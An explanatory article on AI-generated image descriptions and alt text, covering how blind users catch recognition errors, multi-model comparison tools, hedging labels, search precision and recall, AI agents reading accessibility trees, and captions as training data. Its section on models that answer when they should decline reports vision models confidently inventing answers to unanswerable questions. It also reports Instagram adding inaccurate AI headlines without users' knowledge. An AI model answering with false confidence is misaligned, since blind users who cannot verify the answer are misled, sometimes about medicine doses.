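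Participants made many of their checks by touch or sound. An app described one package as possibly an ice pop, but the owner could feel through the plastic that it was corn on the cob. Another participant could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. A third knew from the material that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI called it light blue.

Other checks relied on knowing what the answer should be. People who heard a web address end in "dot corn" knew the software had misread "dot com" and corrected it without thinking. A teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number on an office phone, then dialed the number and reached the school counselor.

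A second tool often helped, but not always. When one participant photographed a room, one app identified a clock and another a hat. Participants took important questions to a sighted person they trusted, but for small ones they asked whoever was around, such as a paratransit driver who could confirm the color of a shirt.

Blind and low-vision people miss many object recognition errors even when they are holding the object. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 15 grocery products, some of which feel alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Participants photographed each product with an app that either named it or answered "Don't know", and then judged whether the name was right. On average, they caught about half of the app's errors. When they repeated the task, they decided faster but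 did not catch significantly more.

#### Which checks work for a photo on a web page

A blind reader has more trouble checking a description of a photo on a web page than a description of a can of soup, because the reader has only the page and the image file.

| Check | Object in the reader's hands | Photo on a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | Often settles the matter | Impossible |
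| A new photo from another angle | Possible | Impossible |
| Knowing the subject already | Works for familiar things | Works for friends and familiar places |
| Comparing with nearby text | Works if another app can read the label | Catches only errors that clash with the text |
| A second tool | Possible | Possible if the reader can save or share the image |
| A sighted person | Works, but takes time | Works, and the person who posted the photo knows most |

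The reader of a stranger's photo can check its description only against the surrounding text, a second tool or other people. The text is a weak check. MacLeod and colleagues' participants explained away even a description of a skateboarder that didn't fit it. Asking the same tool a follow-up question is not much better. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, such answers were wrong far more often than the first descriptions. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was a white cane, and the app went on calling it a hiking pole.

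Asking the person who posted the photo is the best check on social media, although it can take hours and means admitting in public that the picture is inaccessible. On a company's website, there may be nobody to ask. At one minute per image, checking the 67 images on an average home page would take more than an hour, so readers need some sign of which descriptions are worth checking.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

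Chen and colleagues built a tool that looks for such signs by comparing descriptions for the reader. It sends an image and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model splits the nine answers into single facts, groups the facts about the same thing and merges them into one text that keeps every version. In one example, a coffee table has a top of "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)", where the percentages are shares of the nine answers. A shorter summary lists what the models agreed on, where they disagreed and what only one of them mentioned.

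Fifteen blind and low-vision people who already used AI descriptions tested the tool on nine images. Six came from a collection of photos taken by blind people, and three came from Reddit. The researchers chose images likely to produce varying answers, such as a map, blurred products and a picture that called for an opinion. Each person judged three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged text and the summary. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion.

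| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims rightly flagged (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the merged text and summary, participants flagged about five times as many claims as with a single description, but they remained selective. Of the factual claims they flagged, 78% were unsound with a single description (18 of 23) and 88% with the merged text (91 of 104).

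The ratings also repeat a pattern from MacLeod and colleagues' interviews, in which people could be skeptical of the technology and still believe a description they had just heard. Before the test, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They rated individual descriptions at 5.78 when they had nothing to compare them with.

The fivefold figure probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants had more errors to find. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors participants missed. The tool also made some true claims look doubtful. For example, only some of the models mentioned Romania when describing a map, and one participant flagged the mention as unreliable although it was correct.

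Comparing descriptions can't reveal an error that all the models share. Participants gave inconsistency as the reason for 94% of their flags in the merged version. Suppose each of three models gets a certain detail wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on one image in 1,000. If half of each model's errors came from a setting that misled all three in the same way, the reader would hear the same wrong detail from all three in about 5% of images. Three of the four models in Garg and colleagues' test made the same mistake when they took a can of Sprite Zero for Pepsi.

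Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Thirteen found the list of nine descriptions too much to process, since a screen reader user has to remember each description while listening to the next. When participants could upload their own images, 14 of the 18 they chose involved high stakes, such as a medicine, an appliance or the path of a tornado. The method is probably best kept for images like these, since few people would want to hear a report of disagreements for every picture in a feed.

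### Models that answer when they should decline

A reader would need fewer comparisons if models declined to answer whenever the picture did not contain the answer. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that they can be relied on to do so. He says in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that models answer the hardest questions most confidently, "even when the material is insufficient", and that systems need to signal uncertainty in time for users to act on it.

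For the study behind his comments, Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a survey and then tested models. They wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. A third asked about something the video did not show, such as the text on a parcel's unreadable label. The correct response to these was that there was not enough information, but one model answered the parcel question with "Amazon".

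Seven models that accept video correctly answered 56% to 78% of ordinary descriptive questions, such as what color a pair of sandals was. On the unanswerable questions, they scored between 7.7% and 17.7%. When the researchers told the models to reply "Not enough information" where necessary, all of them improved, but most still scored 50% or less. Two improved a great deal, but they also gave that reply to questions they could have answered.

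These scores need some caution. The models were small, openly available ones from 2024. Some of the unanswerable questions were about whether a certain object was in the video, and the scoring guidelines did not allow a plain "no", which would have been a fair answer. The scores also measure whether models declined to answer, not how confident they sounded, so they don't test Søgaard's remark about tone. But larger models share the weakness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, seldom declined to name birds that experienced birdwatchers could not identify from the photo.

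### What a "may be" label is worth

Facebook begins its descriptions with "May be", and Edge used "Appears to be". These phrases help readers recognize that software wrote the text, since an alt attribute holds only words and doesn't record whether a person or a program chose them. If an author accepts a machine's draft in Word, the reader hears it as the author's own description.

The label "May be" appears on every description, so it does not help the reader decide which ones to doubt. Suppose that 10 of 100 descriptions are wrong. If all 100 carry the label, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reader would have to check them all to find the errors. Now suppose that the software labels only the 20 it is least sure of, and that 7 of the 10 wrong ones are among them. A labeled description is then wrong 35% of the time (7 of 20) and an unlabeled one about 4% of the time (3 of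 80), so a reader can find 7 of the 10 errors by checking 20 descriptions.

In Chen and colleagues' test, uncertain language was the reason for 5 of the 24 flags that participants raised against individual descriptions. Hedging is a misleading cue when it doesn't match a description's accuracy. One participant judged the description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

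A hedge is also more useful when it applies to one detail. From "A brown dog, possibly a whippet, on a beach", a neighbor can see what to rely on and what to check, while "May be an image of a whippet on a beach" makes the dog, the breed and the beach equally doubtful. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants wanted accuracy scores for scanned documents because a low score would save time by signaling the need for a sighted reader. Another wanted to know where the doubtful text was. But others expected the extra words to slow them down, and one doubted that software could score its own accuracy without the original to compare with.

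### Wrong text or no text

People who depend on descriptions disagree about whether a wrong one is worse than none. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study accepted some risk of error because they expected most captions to be fairly accurate, while another preferred less information if she could safely retweet it. A third was shocked to learn how wrong some captions had been, but still wanted more information and to decide for themselves whether to trust it.

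The answer depends on how often the description is right and what the reader does with it. Let p be the chance that it is right. Acting on it without a check pays off on average if

p × (benefit when right) > (1 − p) × (harm when wrong)

or, put differently, if the harm of a wrong description is less than p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit of a right one. The error rates from earlier tests give a rough idea of that limit.

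| What the reader hears | Right for each one wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 naming a product in a clear photo | about 65 |
| GPT-4o's first sentence about a user's photo, counting only inventions as errors | about 11 |
| GPT-4.1 naming a product in a flawed photo | about 3 |
| GPT-4o's answer to a follow-up question, leaving out refusals | about 3 |

A wrong detail in the description of a friend's beach photo might lead to an awkward comment, which is perhaps a few times as bad as a right description is good. A short automatic description is therefore better than the word "photo", and the people in Facebook's field test evidently agreed. If the photo shows the dose on a medicine label, the harm of an error could be thousands of times the benefit of saving a phone call to the pharmacist. Even the best ratio in the table is far too low to justify that risk, so giving no answer is safer than giving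 an unchecked one.

Plausible errors do more harm than absurd ones because the reader has no reason to stop and check. The Foundation's respondent gave up using AI for such tasks after it gave the instruction "Chew 4 tablets" for a tube of cream, but "8mg" in place of "6mg" could go unnoticed for months.

Software can give a partial description and note what it could not read. It could describe the tube, give the brand if that is legible and add that it cannot read the directions. The reader would then know what to ask the pharmacist.

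## What wrong and missing descriptions do to search

Alternative text also helps people find pictures. A wrong or missing description can hide a picture from someone who wants it, or show it to someone looking for something else. This affects sighted people as much as blind and low-vision people.

### How a search engine connects a word with a picture

Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, finds pictures through the image elements in a page's code. It does not index pictures that a page loads as a background through its style sheet, and those can't carry an alt attribute either. For the pictures it does index, Google tells site owners that it works out the subject from several sources:

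- the page's text, including captions and image titles, which is why Google advises placing a picture near relevant text
- the alt text, which Google calls the most important attribute for describing an image
- the file name, which gives only "very light clues"
- computer vision, meaning Google's own analysis of the picture

If the picture is a link, its alt text also serves as the text of the link.

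Rijo dates the latest update of this guidance to March 2026, but its list of sources has barely changed in 14 years. Google (2012) named the same sources in a blog post and said that it "may" use computer vision.

Alt text still matters for search, even though software can now recognize images. When a Reddit user asked in 2024 whether it was still needed, John Mueller of Google replied that a photo of a beach might be a relaxing poster, a hotel's beach or the site of a chemical spill, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Describes Importance Of Page Image Is Embedded On For SEO* (2024). Most of that information comes from the page, and the alt text connects the picture to it. He added that site owners waste the alt text, for both users and search engines, if their software looks only at the image file and writes "photo of a beach".

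Because these sources overlap, a single error does limited damage to web search. If a riding school's photo of a horse has the alt text "dog", Google can still use the page's text and the picture itself. If the alt text lacked the right word for 20% of horse photos, the page text lacked it for 10%, and the two gaps were independent, only 2% of the photos would lack the word in both places.

### Searching a library of horse photos

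A photo in a private library often has no page text around it, and its file name may be something like IMG_4031. Pictures in an old slide deck in a company's archive may have little more text to search. Software-generated labels may be the only words a search can match.

Large photo services have used machine labels this way for years. Svetlichnaya (2017), who worked on computer vision at Yahoo, described how automatic labels supported image search on Flickr. Facebook's *Under the hood photo search* explains that the company applied neural networks to the content of photos and combined the results with any searchable text. Before that, people could find a photo only if someone had tagged or captioned it well, according to Facebook's *Building scalable systems to understand content*. The same image recognition also improved Facebook's descriptions for blind people, so a photo it cannot interpret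 may be both undescribed and hard to find.

Suppose a library holds 50 photos of horses. Software has labeled 40 of them "horse" and 6 "dog", and left 4 unlabeled. It has also labeled 5 photos of cows "horse". A search for "horse" returns 45 photos, and 40 of them are right. Precision is 40/45, or 89%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%.

| Correction | Pictures returned | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
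| None | 45 | 40 | 89% | 80% |
| Label the 4 blank photos | 49 | 44 | 90% | 88% |
| Relabel the 6 "dogs" | 51 | 46 | 90% | 92% |
| Relabel the 5 cows | 40 | 40 | 100% | 80% |

The four photos with blank descriptions are missing from every search. The six horses labeled "dog" are missing from the results for "horse" and turn up in the results for "dog". If the library also holds 30 correctly labeled photos of dogs, a search for "dog" returns 36 pictures and its precision is 83%. The search for "cow" has the opposite problem, because it misses photos it should return. If the library has 20 photos of cows, the search finds only 15.

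A hallucination usually affects only searches for the thing the software invented. If the software labels a photo of an empty field "field, horse", the photo wrongly appears in searches for "horse" but is still a correct result for "field". When a label is blocked, as "gorilla" is in Google Photos, a search for it finds none of the matching photos, however well the software recognizes the animal.

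Even correct labels can be too general. Someone looking for a mare named Juno gets no results for her name, and a search for "horse" returns 45 pictures to look through.

People can go missing from search results in the same way. Suppose 12 of the 50 horse photos include a rider, and the software mentions a person in only 7 of them because the other riders have their backs to the camera. A search for "person" then finds 58% of the riders and misses the other five, even if they fill half the frame. A picture editor looking for a photo of a wheelchair user, in a library that labels wheelchair users only as "person", may conclude that it doesn't have one.

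Sighted searchers notice wrong results more easily than missing ones. They see the five cows at once and skip them, but nothing on the screen shows that ten horses are missing. A blind person who relies on the labels hears "horse" 45 times and can't detect either error.

Newer search systems can compare the typed words with the picture directly, using a model such as CLIP. Every picture gets a score for every search, so no photo is missing merely because it has no label. But the system can still rank pictures in the wrong order. In a search for "horse", a cow in a paddock may rank above a horse in a kitchen, and the searcher may stop scrolling before reaching the horse.

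### Whether machine-written alt text affects ranking

Google has said that alt text counts for a little in ordinary web search and a lot in image search. Search Engine Roundtable relayed this answer from Google+, a social network that closed in 2019. Google's reason for the small effect in web search was that the words in alt text usually appear elsewhere on the page, so repeating them changes nothing. Google is the best source for what its own system uses, but it has not published how much weight alt text carries.

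Google has not announced any bonus or penalty for alt text written by software. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google changed its guidance on 1 October 2026. Google now calls it "critical" for a person to check AI-generated content before publication, including alt text, page titles, page descriptions and structured data, all of which can appear in search results. It did not say that its rankings had changed. Google still warns that generating many pages without adding value may break its spam policy, but a useful page with machine-written alt text is a different case.

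Companies that sell or supply automatic descriptions make stronger claims. In *Making research more accessible*, Springer Nature says that it provides AI-written alt text for research figures, which authors review in their proofs, and that this helps search engines index the figures. The indexing benefit is plausible, since Google reads alt text, but it is the publisher's claim, not a measured result. A vendor's guide, *Image alt text SEO best practices*, advertises a WordPress tool that adds a page's chosen search phrase to the generated alt text while keeping it readable.

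The vendor's method can add things to the description that the picture doesn't show, because the search phrase comes from what the site owner wants to sell. If a page about ceramic mugs includes a portrait of the potter, inserting "ceramic mug" would describe an object that is not in the photo.

Nobody appears to have published a fair test of these claims. One way to run it would be to take several thousand similar product photos without alt text, add machine-written text to a random half, and compare the two halves' visits from image search some months later.

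### Automatic text on Facebook and Instagram

Google has indexed Facebook's automatic alt text on public pages. The recruiting blog booleanstrings (2020) showed in *Hack* that searching Google Images for phrases such as "image may contain 7 people" brought up matching Facebook photos. The phrases were in the code that Google read but were not visible on the Facebook pages.

The blog recommended the method for finding job candidates. Facebook's text also included words that appeared in pictures, after the phrase "text that says", so a recruiter could look for photographed lists of names. A feature built for blind people had made strangers easier to find, which is a reason to be careful about adding names to automatic descriptions of public photos. The post dates from October 2020, and Facebook has since changed its opening phrase to "May be", so the post does not show what Google indexes now.

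The evidence for Instagram is weaker. Since 10 July 2025, Instagram has let search engines show public posts from business and creator accounts whose owners are over 18, unless the owner opts out. PPC Land's *Instagram content becomes searchable on Google starting July 10* reports that Google was already listing more than 600,000 Instagram videos in Italy alone before the change. It also advises marketers that their alt text becomes searchable, which is likely if Google can read the text in the page's code. This does not establish that Google indexes the descriptions that Instagram's software writes.

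Instagram writes separate text for search engines. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* reported that the platform was adding headlines to people's posts without their knowledge. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* found that these headlines were separate from the alt text and appeared only in the page's code and in search results. One of Engadget's editors had posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he had created, and Instagram's text called it Floramino, which is a different game.

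Meta confirmed that it had recently begun using AI to write titles for search results and said the titles might not always be accurate. A user can avoid them by turning off search indexing, but that appears to remove all of the account's posts from search. Like automatic alt text, the titles are easy for the poster to miss because they do not appear in the post.

### Where searchers and listeners need different text

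Google's example of bad alt text for a photo of a puppy has 28 words, including "pups", "doggies", "wolfhound" and "cheap dogfood". At 180 words a minute, a screen reader would take about nine seconds to speak it, and the listener still wouldn't know what the puppy is doing. The text would also match searches for several breeds not in the picture. Google warns that such keyword stuffing may cause it to treat a site as spam. Its best example, "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch", works for both searchers and listeners.

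Google, like W3C, advises leaving the alt text of decorative images empty, but site owners who want visitors from image search may be tempted to describe every picture. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google leave alt text empty for decorative images* quotes one site owner who worried that empty alt text would invite an accessibility lawsuit.

Google's advice and the needs of blind readers therefore mostly agree on the open web, where the rest of the page provides other words to search. They conflict more in a private image library. A picture editor benefits if a photo of a board meeting has 30 labels, including "wheelchair", "window", "water glass" and each person's name, but someone listening to a news story about the company's profits needs one short sentence. Google's writing course advises authors to leave demographic details out of alt text unless they are crucial to understanding the image,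 yet a picture editor may be searching for those details.

A library can serve both searchers and blind readers by keeping the alt text short and storing search labels in a separate field. If it has only one field, the software that fills it has to favor one or the other. Linked images can have the same problem. "International Travel" is the right alt text for a globe that links to a travel page, but it won't help people searching for pictures of globes. Google can find the globe by computer vision, but a simple library search can't.

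### How AI agents read alt text

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping for a person, now also use alt text. When a browser loads a page, it builds an accessibility tree, a simplified list of the page's headings, links, buttons and images with their names. Screen readers use this tree, where an image's alt text becomes its name.

Kulikowski and More explain in *Build agent-friendly websites* that agents can also read a page's code or analyze a screenshot with a vision model. Screenshots are slow and expensive to analyze, while the accessibility tree is short and identifies which elements are buttons. Agents combine these methods differently, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a tool that lets a model operate a browser, relies on the tree without a vision model. OpenAI's Computer-Using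 Agent worked mainly from screenshots. OpenAI tells site owners that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses the labels that support screen readers.

An agent that reads only the accessibility tree, like a blind reader, gets nothing useful from an image without alt text and can't tell that "red collar" is wrong if the photo shows a blue one. Search Engine Journal argues that a wrong label harms an agent more than a missing one because the agent will treat it as true. That holds for agents without vision, but an agent that also takes a screenshot can check the label against the image. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends using both the tree and screenshots because so many sites have incomplete labels.

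Many elements in phone apps also lack descriptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined 17.4 million screen elements in two collections that researchers use to train and test agents on Android phones. In the 2024 collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. About 42% of its images had none, compared with 90% in the 2017 collection. The two collections cover different apps, so this doesn't show that apps improved by that much. Some of the undescribed images were probably decorative, which would make the real gaps smaller.

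In the newer collection, the buttons and other tappable graphics without text that agents had to use in the recorded tasks were also 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than others on the same screens. An agent that does well on these tasks may therefore do worse on ordinary screens, where more controls lack descriptions.

Google tells site owners that its usual image advice also applies to its AI search features, and that AI systems can understand a page without special files or rewritten text.

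### Alt text as training data

Image models learn partly from the alt text that people write for websites. Conceptual Captions, which Google researchers published in 2018, pairs about 3.3 million pictures with cleaned text from the web. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives an example in which the original alt text named a Pakistani worker, the Taj Mahal Hotel, the town of Balakot and a date in November 2005. The cleaned version is "a worker helps to clear the debris."

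The cleaning makes sense for training, because a model cannot learn to read a date or a town from pixels that don't show them. But a model trained on the cleaned pairs learns to leave out names, even when no privacy policy requires it. It also learns a different task from writing alt text, since the original alt text told the reader where and when the picture was taken.

LAION-5B, a much larger collection, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Its makers used CLIP to keep only pairs whose text matched the image. A picture of a globe with the alt text "International Travel" would probably score badly, although the text is right for its page. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes web captions as short, noisy and more concerned with context than with what the picture shows, but context is often the reason blind readers need alt text.

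Developers have therefore largely switched to using multimodal models to write new descriptions for training pictures, and the evidence mostly supports this change. *OpenVision 2* (2025) compared image encoders trained on raw alt text with encoders trained on machine-written captions, and those trained on raw alt text did worst. Machine captions raised the score on TextVQA, a test of answering questions about text in photos, by 5.1 points from 51.8, and the score on a broader reading test by 53 points from 238. In one version, the captioning model was given the original alt text along with the picture, which gives it a chance to keep names and places it could not have recognized from the picture alone.

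Training may also tolerate some errors. *i1* (2026) trained a text-to-image model on captions written for whole images in one run and for cropped images in another. The whole-image captions could mention objects cropped out of the training picture, yet both runs gave similar results. Training on several captions per image helped more.

Machine captions also have drawbacks. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) compared them with captions that users had written for videos. A model trained on the machine captions was much better at matching videos with text but worse at sorting videos into categories. The researchers suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the machine captions. They had a language model rewrite the captions to remove it.

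Researchers generated the captions in these experiments with a model they had chosen. The machine-written alt text that a crawler collects from the web is much more mixed. It may come from a concept tagger, an old version of Word or a shop's plug-in that adds search phrases, and the alt attribute does not record which. The experiments' favorable results don't extend to that mixture.

Even a good captioning model can pass on its regular mistakes to models trained on its captions. A caption that mentions an object just outside the frame is only mildly wrong, because the object was in the original photo. But a model that always mistakes sheep in kitchens for cats would give the next model thousands of captions that label indoor sheep as cats.
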